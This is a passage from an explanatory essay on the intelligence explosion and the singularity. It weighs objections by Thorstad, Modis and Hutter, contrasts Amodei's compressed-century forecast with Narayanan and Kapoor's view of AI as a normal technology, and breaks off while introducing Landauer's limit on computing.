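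Recent measurements fit both readings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and in November that a new record of 174 was above the earlier trend. A steady 14 points a year looks like the linear progress that Thorstad describes, but an ECI point has no natural size, so a model with 14 more points could be slightly more able or several times as able.

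Thorstad also challenged supporters to name a plausible measure that rises exponentially, and they now have one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR (2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. But most of the tasks involve software, and less than two years of growth can't show that the trend will last. Developers have also greatly increased their spending on chips, so the trend doesn't show how much ability each extra chip adds.

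Better software can also improve performance. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program running on a single ordinary computer from 1994 could have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue did so several years later with far more computing power. An intelligence explosion in software would depend on improvements of this kind.

Extra chips can also run more copies of a system instead of making one copy more intelligent. One reader of *Rebooting the singularity* doubted that five copies of ChatGPT would produce ideas five times as good, and warned that a company staffed by clones would share every blind spot. Davidson's co-author replied that the copies would work on different tasks at the same time. A company that keeps hiring also has to accept weaker and weaker engineers, whereas every copy of its best engineer would be equally good. This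 is a good answer for research that divides into many separate experiments, but a poor one for a problem that needs a single new idea, because a thousand copies might all miss it.

### Thorstad's objections to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds that design ability rises at least in step with intelligence. Thorstad objects that Chalmers bases this on a single comparison between Turing and an average person, and that the comparison comes from the earliest days of computing, when researchers had not yet made the easy discoveries.

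He also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they couldn't have designed a computer. The gap between Turing's design ability and an average person's may have been larger than Chalmers assumes. And since it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything, the example doesn't show a designer building a better designer.

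The objection that Chalmers relies on one early comparison succeeds, because his argument needs the pattern to last and he has no evidence that it does. The objection about design ability succeeds only in part, because he can restate his argument in terms of design ability alone, and today's AI systems, unlike Turing's machines, do help to design their successors. Neither objection shows that the thesis is false. Researchers can now try to measure the feedback directly, but Forethought's estimate for software, an r of around 1, is too close to the threshold to support either side.

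Another comment on *Summary* describes a version of the argument that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence. If AI research made a year of a researcher's work cheaper fast enough, the total amount of research could grow hyperbolically even though each advance was harder than the last. Machines might then do orders of magnitude more intellectual work for people, even if no single machine was orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person. Thorstad's objections to Chalmers don't apply to this version, though it could still fail because new ideas are hard to find.

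Bostrom's argument depends on low recalcitrance, meaning that AI stays easy to improve. Thorstad accepts several of the developments that Bostrom describes. If engineers simulated a human brain on a computer, they would probably improve the simulation quickly at first. Developers can also train systems on more text, such as the whole Library of Congress, or buy better hardware. But none of this implies that improvement would continue all the way to superintelligence. Thorstad points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it has helped us only to a limited extent. He regards Bostrom's other suggestions, such as one clever insight that produces superintelligence in a single leap, as restatements of the hope behind the singularity hypothesis.

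Training on enormous amounts of text gave language models broader abilities than one would expect from Thorstad's remark about the library. But those abilities developed gradually, over several years of rising investment.

Thorstad's most damaging objection is to Bostrom's hyperbola, which reaches infinite intelligence at 18 months because Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence. Bostrom supports this by supposing that the capacity of AI systems has doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, since doubling hardware capacity took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Intelligence also rose more slowly than hardware capacity. If recalcitrance has been rising, Bostrom's formula doesn't even give exponential growth.

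This removes the historical support for an explosion in 18 months. But Bostrom introduced the figures with "suppose", so he may have meant them as an illustration. The research figures are also for chips, and software could be easier or harder to improve.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds mathematically that growth that reaches infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. It highlights generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. If each round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and twelve finite improvements can't produce an infinite result. Growth could still be faster than exponential if each round brought a larger percentage gain than the one before.

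### Growth that follows an S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that every natural growth process that looks exponential turns out to follow a logistic (S-shaped) curve and eventually levels off. Kurzweil answers such objections by saying that a new S-curve begins when an old one levels off. Modis replies that the whole series forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

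He also tries to estimate how high the ceiling is. In his view, a growing quantity has no serious effect on society until it reaches about a tenth of its ceiling, and by about 13 per cent the curve is visibly no longer exponential. He finds that American oil production, transistor counts and world population all began to look explosive at 7 to 13 per cent of their ceilings. He concludes that a trend that looks explosive today can grow at most 14-fold, far too little for a singularity.

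Computer chips don't fit this rule. Doubling every two years from 1972 would have given the best chips of 1992 about 3.6 million transistors. Computers had already changed office work by then, yet the best chips of 2022 had some 30,000 times as many transistors. A technology can have large effects long before it nears its limits, because those effects depend on what it can do at the time.

Some of Modis's forecasts have also failed. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise by no more than another factor of eight. The same doubling rule gives about 3.7 billion transistors for 2012, which would put his limit near 30 billion, but the figure for 2022 was 114 billion. The comparison is rough, because Modis was counting Intel's processors. He also thought internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, but about nine in ten Americans now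 use it.

Modis has applied the same method to human history as a whole. He lists major milestones, such as the domestication of fire, the printing press and the internet, and treats them all as equally important. To calculate how much complexity each one added to human life, he divides its importance by the number of years until the next milestone, so milestones that come close together count for more. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) fits a logistic curve to total complexity, and the curve stood at 50.1 per cent of its ceiling in 1990. On this account, change is fastest around our own time and will soon slow down.

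Modis had used a logistic curve to forecast the next milestone for about 2033. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as that milestone, ten years early, and expects another around 2050 to 2052. The exponential alternative did worse, since it implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. But the result depends heavily on which events count as milestones. The latest list combines suggestions from several scientists, ChatGPT and Modis, and one more milestone before 2050 could mean further acceleration instead of the predicted slowdown.

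The computer scientist Nick Szabo bases his S-curve on physics instead of past trends. Computers are made of matter, so the amount of computing people can do depends on how many particles they can reach. Even if people spread out in every direction at the speed of light, the volume they could reach would grow only with the cube of time. It would be growing by 3 per cent a year after a century and by 0.3 per cent a year after a millennium. Unless physicists discover new laws, all exponential growth in computing must eventually slow.

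Szabo's argument rules out a pure singularity under known physics, but it doesn't show that growth will slow soon. People can know that a ceiling exists without knowing how high it is, as Modis's own figures for world population illustrate. The S-curve he fitted to data from 1900 to 2009 stays below about 10 billion people, while the one he fitted to the past 2,000 years has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion. An intelligence explosion would end early if the ceiling for machine intelligence is ten times the human level, but a ceiling of a million times the human level would leave room for everything that Chalmers, Loosemore and Goertzel predict.

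## The middle positions: a fast change that levels off, or gradual change

Many people reject the pure singularity but still expect AI to transform society. Some expect a fast change that fits decades of progress into a few years and then levels off. Others expect the transformation to take decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly however good the technology becomes.

### Amodei's compressed century

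Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast of a bounded acceleration in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The forecast begins with the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, which he defines as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering. He repeats this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay about AI's risks. In 2024 he thought such a model could come as early as 2026, according to e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*.

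Economists call land, labour and capital factors of production, and adding more of one helps little when another is scarce. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes Amodei's example of an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei treats intelligence as another factor of production. The marginal returns to intelligence, meaning the extra progress that extra intelligence brings, depend on what else the task needs. Economists have taken up the idea, and Benjamin Jones opens a 2026 paper on AI with Amodei's account of it.

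*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists the five things that Amodei expects to limit even a very intelligent AI:

1. Experiments take real time.
2. Some problems need new data that nobody can produce instantly.
3. Some systems are too complex to predict or control well.
4. People may resist a change, and some processes can't go ahead without them.
5. The laws of physics set hard limits.

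Suppose, for example, that a new drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of experiments and trials (the numbers are invented). An AI that did the thinking a hundred times faster would cut the total from ten years to just over eight. But slow trials don't limit how many drugs researchers can test at once. If AI found ten times as many good candidates, and hospitals had enough patients and staff to test them all, ten times as many drugs would reach patients after those eight years.

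Amodei expects factors other than intelligence to limit AI heavily at first. He thinks AI would find ways around most of them over time, though not around the laws of physics. He predicts that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

One of his reasons is that a tiny number of researchers make most of the important discoveries in biology, often several each. He infers that discovery depends on skill and not on luck, so more skill should bring more discoveries. Glenn Lockwood, who works on supercomputers, found the argument "powerfully compelling" in his notes on the essay. It is weaker than he suggests, because a great discovery also brings a scientist more money and better colleagues, which would make a second discovery more likely even without exceptional skill.

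Amodei is also open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical of 100 years in one year. The first scenario is at least as fast on average, so his doubt is about whether so much could happen so soon, before AI has had time to get around the slow steps.

Amodei applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. He thinks that powerful AI will probably help create still more powerful AI, but that diminishing returns to intelligence will make the effect smaller than people might imagine. His company, Anthropic, was more urgent in 2026, warning that recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

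The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion, goes further than Amodei, who thinks that intelligence runs into outside limits. Chollet suspects that intelligence itself has a maximum. He describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with a best possible value, and compares improving it to making a ball rounder instead of a tower taller. He accepts that even intelligent people haven't quite reached the maximum. If he is right, an intelligence explosion would soon level off, but machines could still outperform people by working faster and in greater numbers.

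### Direction, speed and scale

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) offers a useful way to sort these disagreements in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three predictions: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very soon after. Each prediction combines a direction with a speed and a scale.

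Williams is sceptical of these predictions as a whole and, like Thorstad, puts the burden of proof on the people who make them. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that the change will be slower, more uneven and less powerful than predicted. None of them is decisive, so he wants sceptics to take seriously the possibility that they are wrong.

He also points out that sceptics have a poor record of predicting what AI can do. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, until then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

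The record is less favourable on AI's social effects. Williams praises the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario about AI up to 2026. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree that its technical predictions were remarkably accurate. But they write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and that Kokotajlo conceded this. Someone who can predict AI's abilities may therefore be no better than anyone else at predicting its social effects.

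### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known advocates of the gradual view, which they set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they compare it to electricity and the internet, not because they think it is unimportant. They expect its abilities to keep increasing but its effects to come slowly, because a new ability has to pass through several stages before it changes the economy. Narayanan gives an example of each stage in a set of slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

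| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others |
| Innovation, which turns methods into products | An AI code editor | Products must be reliable, and much of the knowledge they need isn't written down |
| Early adoption by individuals | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to change their habits and learn the risks |
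| Adaptation by organisations and society | Software tailored to each person | Firms, laws and social norms have to change |

The later stages take longest. The original essay uses "adoption" for one person's or firm's decision to use a technology and "diffusion" for its spread through society. Electricity is the main example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who adopted it gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. They could learn this only by experimenting.

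Products can also be slow to develop when mistakes are dangerous. The AI system AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more places and collect better data, but this took over two decades because nobody could safely let them make millions of mistakes on the road. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gives two reasons for such delays: developers have to wait for real-world data, and people may not want to test a system that still has faults.

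The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the condition.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people confuse access to AI with use of it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on a given day. These figures predate the much more capable AI agents of 2026, so they are weak evidence of how fast people are adopting AI now.

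The comparison with electricity may also exaggerate the delay. An electric motor couldn't help a factory owner work out a better layout, whereas AI can help a firm write new procedures, train its staff and connect its computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that overcoming some of the most difficult obstacles requires collective decisions. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of keeping it.

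*Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, accepts that some effects of AI may not be slow. It says an attacker can use AI to cause harm without first reorganising a company, so dangerous uses could spread faster than beneficial ones.

### What changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor became more open to the idea of recursive self-improvement as models grew stronger. In September 2025 they wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to it. They argued that it wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI system, so a better technical design can't remove them. They admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself.

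Narayanan (2026) made that possibility part of the main argument in a July lecture to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* He said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. Even if a company achieved recursive self-improvement within the next year, he argued, nothing it did in its laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He still expects the economic transformation to take a couple of decades.

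His example of software engineering shows why faster AI may have limited effects. Writing and fixing code was only about a third of an engineer's work, he says, and the rest was deciding what to build, testing it and taking responsibility for it. If engineers wrote and fixed code eight times as fast and nothing else changed, they would finish a project only about 1.4 times as fast, or 1.5 times as fast if coding took no time at all. This limit holds only while people do the rest of the work, and AI already does some of the testing.

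Narayanan also argued in July that AI was nowhere close to the creative leaps of great scientists. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis four months later counts against this, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. He had said that AI does much better on tasks whose results are easy to check. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports a test on work that is harder to check. AI agents did open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected their papers.

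The three authors have founded a research organisation, STABL, which will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement and study what slows the use of AI. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They also count Amodei's compressed century as an example of technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle in society. This is unfair to *Machines of Loving Grace*, since Amodei lists the obstacles himself. He and the three authors disagree about how quickly AI could get around them.

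Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people helped by AI. Williams counts Narayanan among the responsible sceptics, but here Narayanan disputes the direction of the superintelligence perspective as well as its speed and scale.

### The predictions side by side

Neither side gives a full set of forecasts for 2030 and 2035. We can turn Amodei's estimate for biology into dates by assuming that powerful AI arrives at the end of 2026 and that progress then runs at a steady pace. Each calendar year would bring five years of progress in his slowest case (50 years of progress in 10) and twenty in his fastest (100 years in 5). Since he expects a slow start, this method probably overstates progress by 2030.

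Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to describe 2035 because they think political and institutional choices could lead to very different futures. But in 2025 they predicted that 2027 would look "pretty much like" 2025.

| Area | Amodei | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | AI probably helps to build better AI, with less effect than people imagine. No figure for either year. | Automation increases gradually, though a sudden break is possible. No figure for either year. |
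| GDP growth | An aspiration of 20 per cent a year in developing countries, not a forecast for either year. | No figure for either year. |
| Medicine | 20 to 80 years of progress by the end of 2030, and 45 to 100 by the end of 2035. | No figure for either year. Drug trials remain slow unless institutions change them. |
| Institutions | They slow AI down at first, and AI later finds ways around many of the obstacles. No figure for either year. | They are still adapting in both years, since the process takes decades. |

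The economy of 2026 can't yet show who is right. In their May essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American economic growth was average and unemployment below 5 per cent, as one would expect with a normal technology. But Amodei also expects obstacles to hold AI back at first. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly argues that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't show AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies.

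Amodei's forecast would be wrong if researchers had powerful AI for ten years and biology advanced at about its old pace. It would also be wrong if biology made a full century of progress in the first year, which is faster than he predicts. His definition of powerful AI makes the forecast harder to test, because people can disagree about whether a model is good enough in "most relevant fields" and so about when the ten years began.

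Narayanan and Kapoor say that a new breakthrough in AI's abilities wouldn't count against their view. A large jump in productivity across the economy would, if it came within a year or two of a new model and before most firms had reorganised. They have also made two predictions that researchers can test sooner. They expect that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions test their doubts about superintelligence more than their claim that technology spreads slowly.

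Medicine may offer the clearest test of that claim. Narayanan says that clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, though others usually give that time for the whole development of a drug. At that pace, a treatment that researchers began to develop in 2026 would reach patients between 2036 and 2041, too late for most of Amodei's compressed century. Kapoor and colleagues now want to find out whether computer simulations and different rules could speed up testing. If regulators approved many new treatments in a few years without lowering their standards of evidence, Amodei's forecast would look much more plausible.

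## Whether the idea is coherent

A forecast of a singularity is harder to check than a forecast about new medicines, because people agree on what counts as an approved drug, but it is less clear what would count as a singularity. If it is an infinite quantity, nobody could observe it. If it is a very fast rise in intelligence, the claim means little without a way to measure intelligence. If it is a limit on prediction, it may not be an event with a date.

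### The day world population was due to become infinite

In 1960 the cybernetics researcher Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87 (mid-November 2026), the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and N goes to infinity. The day they chose, Friday 13 November, was also von Foerster's birthday, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

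In many species, a larger population means more competition for food, which slows growth. Von Foerster's team based the formula on the assumption that people are different because they can communicate and so cooperate. A larger human population would then cope better with nature and grow at a higher percentage rate. The team fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, and put the margin of error on the date at five and a half years either way. With their figures, the exponent p in the growth equation is almost exactly 2.

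| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.8 | about 1 |
| 1925 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The first three actual figures come from TechSpot, and the last is a United Nations estimate in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026). The world had about 8.3 billion people on 13 November 2026.

The trend broke because families began to have fewer children. Population growth peaked in the 1960s and had fallen below 1 per cent a year by 2020 (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*). The formula required growth of more than 14 per cent that year.

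This change did not show in the total population for a long time. The cybernetics researcher Stuart Umpleby lists a 1987 *Science* article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The title was accurate, since there were more people than the formula predicted, but the formula needed growth of 2.5 per cent that year and the real figure was below 2. The total fell behind only in the mid-1990s, some thirty years after the feedback had weakened. The growth rate is therefore a better guide than the level to whether hyperbolic growth will continue, because the level can keep up with the curve for decades after the cause of the growth has gone.

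The formula could never have held until the date at which it gives an infinite population. It makes the population double in half of whatever time remains, so with eighteen months to go the doubling takes nine months, and every woman and girl on Earth would have to give birth to twins. It also fails for the distant past, since it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. This case fits Sandberg's view that an infinite value marks the limit of where a model applies. But a model can fail well before its curve reaches infinity, and this one failed about sixty years early.

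TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't really believe in an infinite population. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with him and calls the forecast tongue-in-cheek. Rocha says von Foerster wanted people to control population growth before the planet's finite resources limited it.

Better data don't remove the infinity either. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko used figures up to 2023 and found a period of hyperbolic growth that began around 1700. The curve for that period reaches infinity in 2030. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The forecasts differ so much because the United Nations models births and deaths, while the hyperbola extends a relationship that no longer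 holds.

### When a machine's capability could become infinite

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) apply the same mathematics to AI in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. They write a machine's capability as I(t) and define a singularity as finite-time blow-up, meaning that I(t) goes to infinity as t approaches some finite date T. They also count cases where capability stays finite but its rate of increase becomes infinite. Growth that goes on forever doesn't qualify, even if it is faster than any exponential, so long as capability and its rate of increase are finite on every date.

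Blow-up depends on the total feedback exponent, which corresponds to p in the growth equation. This exponent adds up the effects of several routes by which a more capable machine speeds up its own improvement. If it stays above 1, blow-up follows. If it is 1 or less, blow-up is impossible unless outside factors themselves become infinite.

As an invented example, suppose better software alone contributes 0.8. Suppose also that 1 per cent more capability brings in 0.6 per cent more computing power, and that 1 per cent more computing power speeds up improvement by 0.5 per cent. The added computing power then contributes 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, which raises the total to 1.1. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the total would fall back to 0.8 and blow-up would be impossible.

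Jafari and colleagues then ask when limits on resources rule out blow-up whatever the machine does.

| Factor | Condition | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Memory and data links can carry only so many bits per second | Yes |
| Energy | The power supply is finite, and erasing a bit uses a minimum amount of energy | Yes |
| Capital | Loans are limited and cost money, and equipment gets dearer as orders rise, so capital grows exponentially at most | Probably |
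| Capability | The improvement from a given amount of resources rises no faster than capability itself | Unknown |

A finite supply of compute and energy rules out infinite capability only if the condition on capability also holds. Let Φ(I) be the improvement that a machine of capability I gets from one unit of resources. The integral of dI/Φ(I), from today's capability to infinity, is the total resources the machine needs to become infinitely capable. If Φ(I) = I, this total is infinite, so no finite power supply could be enough. If Φ(I) = I² and the machine starts at I = 1, the total is exactly one unit. The machine would then become infinitely capable on a fixed supply of electricity, because a limit on power restricts how many operations it performs but not how much it improves with each one.

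The paper's treatment of capital contains a mistake. In one case study, capital becomes infinite at a finite date, yet the paper concludes that capability stays finite if the feedback exponent is 1 or less. Under the paper's assumptions, infinite capital would buy enough computing power to make capability infinite on the same date. The mistake matters little in practice, since the paper also shows that realistic limits on borrowing and supply would keep capital finite.

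The paper proposes ways to measure the feedback exponent but reports no measurements. Forethought's rough estimate for software lies on the boundary between the two outcomes. But no machine could stay above the boundary all the way to infinity. With a finite power supply, it can perform only a finite number of operations before any given date, so it can produce only a finite number of proofs, designs, programs or anything else people can count. A score could become infinite, but only if its scale allowed infinite values.

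The scale that Jafari and colleagues recommend rules out infinite capability, however much energy, compute or capital is available. It measures how close a machine's error rate is to the lowest achievable rate, and capability rises by one unit each time the ratio of the first to the second falls by a factor of about 2.7. A machine that starts at 20 times the lowest achievable rate can therefore gain only about three units before it reaches that rate.

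### Whether "a thousand times more intelligent" means anything

Supporters who expect a finite explosion still need a way to measure its size. Multiples such as Loosemore and Goertzel's 1,000 times human intelligence make sense only on a scale with a true zero and equal units. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. IQ tests have a similar problem. Their designers set the average at 100 and score people by their distance from it, so an IQ of 200 doesn't mean twice the average person's intelligence. Some critics whom Thorstad cites go further and doubt that general intelligence is a coherent concept.

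Chalmers can avoid the word "intelligence" by talking about any ability that helps to create more of itself. This works well when the ability has natural units. If a new program reaches a given test score with a thousandth of the computing power that an old one needed, it is a thousand times more efficient, and anyone with both programs can check this. The approach works less well for the ability to design AI, which matters most to his argument. A good designer here is one that builds machines that are themselves good designers, so the definition is circular. Measuring the computing power a program needs would avoid the circularity, but a program that needs a thousandth as much is not obviously a thousand times more intelligent.

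In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter mostly accepts Chalmers's argument. But he complains that it leaves unclear what a society of extremely intelligent beings would be like and what it would mean for their intelligence to explode.

Another reply is to combine many tests into one index, such as the ECI, but the designers of an index choose its scale. Suppose an index stands at 160 and rises by 14 points a year. The table shows the same imaginary models on three scales, where S is the original score.

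| Scale | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 160 | 174 | 188 | 202 |
| 2^((S − 160)/14) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 42/(202 − S) | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | infinite |

Progress is linear on the first scale, exponential on the second and hyperbolic on the third, even though all three rank the same models in the same order. An index can therefore show that AI is improving, and even that it has begun to improve faster on that scale, but it can't show an explosion unless there is an independent reason to prefer one scale to the others.

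Hutter uses chess to show that whether intelligence reaches a singularity can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose perfect play counts as an intelligence of 1, and a program's intelligence, I, rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a year. If researchers report 1/(1 − I) instead of I, the score is 10 when I is 0.9, 100 when I is 0.99, and infinite at the end of the year, although the program has only learned to play perfectly. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a program at 1 doesn't seem infinitely more intelligent than one at 0.001. His example also contradicts a claim by Jafari and colleagues that their tests for a singularity give the same answer under any rescaling of the error rates that preserves their order.

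Hutter offers a general scale, defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score, between 0 and 1, is its average performance across all environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, has the top score, although machines could keep getting closer to it. Taken at face value, this upper bound makes an intelligence explosion impossible.

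Hutter doesn't think the bound settles the question. In a society of machines close to the maximum score, a tiny advantage might still decide which ones survived. Nobody knows where people are on the scale. If they are near the bottom, the rise to the top could look like an explosion to them. If they are near the top, which Hutter doubts but can't rule out, machines would be more intelligent than people but still comprehensible to them.

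The objection about measurement therefore defeats claims that one mind is several times as intelligent as another, but it does not defeat Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine. Such a machine only has to beat every person at every intellectual activity, which requires a ranking but no units. Claims about the effects of intelligence also avoid the objection, because people can count the problems machines solve in a year and the hours of human work they replace.

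### Faster minds, seen from inside and outside

Hutter argues that an increase in speed may not be an increase in intelligence at all, although speed has natural units and so might seem to offer the clearest kind of explosion. He imagines software minds living in a simulated world, run on a computer that keeps getting faster. The outcome depends on how they use the extra computing power.

| Use of the extra power | What the minds notice | What people outside notice |
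|---|---|---|
| Run the minds and their world faster | Nothing inside changes, but the outside world seems to slow down | The minds speed up until nobody can follow them |
| Add more minds | Their society grows, but no individual becomes more intelligent | The society may produce more inventions per year |
| Run only the minds faster | They have longer to think about each observation | They make better decisions in a given time |

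If the computer runs everything faster, the minds' lives feel the same to them, because the events they think about speed up as much as their thoughts do. If the computer's speed rose hyperbolically, the minds could live through an infinite future before a finite date on our calendar. To them, the outside world would slow down until it stopped. Hutter compares this with a black hole, where the roles are reversed. An astronaut who falls in reaches the centre in a finite time by her own clock, while observers far away never see her cross the horizon.

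People outside would not see an intelligence explosion either. At first they could record the minds and play the recordings in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. Later their equipment would be too slow, and they could measure only crude properties such as heat. The signals might also look random, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither the minds inside nor the people outside experience one.

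His argument shows that speed and intelligence are different, but it depends on a sealed world. Real AI systems write software, prove theorems and advise people in a world that doesn't speed up with them, so they resemble the minds in the last row of the table. Hutter agrees that a faster agent in an unchanged environment makes more intelligent decisions in a given time.

People outside could also judge such machines by their results. A mathematician can check a short proof without following the billions of steps that led to it, and anyone can see whether a new battery works. Hutter himself distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes a steadily better computer, from an outward one, in which more and more matter becomes computers. People could overlook an inward explosion, but an outward one would compete with them for land, energy and materials.

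### A horizon that moves with the observer

Vinge's singularity is the point beyond which people can't predict events. That limit moves forward with time, although the comparison with a black hole suggests a fixed position. People in 1900 couldn't have described the internet, and people in 1950 couldn't have described today's language models. If forecasters can always see about twenty years ahead, their limit is 2046 today and will be 2056 in ten years. The singularity wouldn't then be an event, because nobody would ever reach it.

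It could become an event if the distance to the horizon shrank. Suppose that forecasters can see twenty years ahead in 2026 but only ten years ahead in 2036. The horizon is 2046 in both cases, and if the distance keeps falling by a year every year, forecasters in 2046 will not be able to see ahead at all. Vinge's argument gives a reason to expect some shrinking. If technology began to change ten times as fast, knowledge that used to be good for twenty years might be good for only two. That drop would be a real change with an approximate date, even if the distance never reached zero.

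How far ahead anyone can predict also depends on the question. An amateur chess player can't predict a grandmaster's next move but can confidently predict that the grandmaster will win. Hutter similarly predicts how competing software minds would behave without knowing their thoughts. He argues that those that try to acquire more computing power will tend to spread, so their society will use up whatever computing power it has. The laws of physics would presumably also still apply.

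The claim that nothing is predictable after the singularity is too strong. It would undermine most of what people say about the subject, including predictions that machines will go on improving or that people will lose control of them. The weaker claim, that useful forecasts will reach less and less far ahead, is coherent, and researchers could test it by comparing the accuracy of, say, five-year forecasts made in different decades. One famous miss, such as AI's gold medal at the mathematical Olympiad, can't show a trend, because forecasters have always missed some things.

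### The readings that survive

A pure singularity, in which a quantity becomes infinite, is coherent as mathematics, but nothing countable in a machine's output can become infinite. A score can, though this may be only because of the scale chosen. The prediction horizon is still coherent as a claim about how far ahead people can predict, provided that this distance shrinks.

The most useful reading of the singularity is very fast change. A claim of this kind needs to specify a quantity with real units, how much it will change, and over what period. "AI will do a century's worth of today's medical research in ten years" does this reasonably well, although people could disagree about what counts as a century's worth, while "AI will become a thousand times more intelligent" does not. A large, finite acceleration is therefore a coherent idea, and how large it could be depends first on how far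 the laws of physics allow machines to improve beyond today's.

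## How far away the physical and mathematical limits are

### Limits on every computer

Computers turn electricity into heat, and thermodynamics sets a minimum for part of that heat. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, releases at least this much energy:

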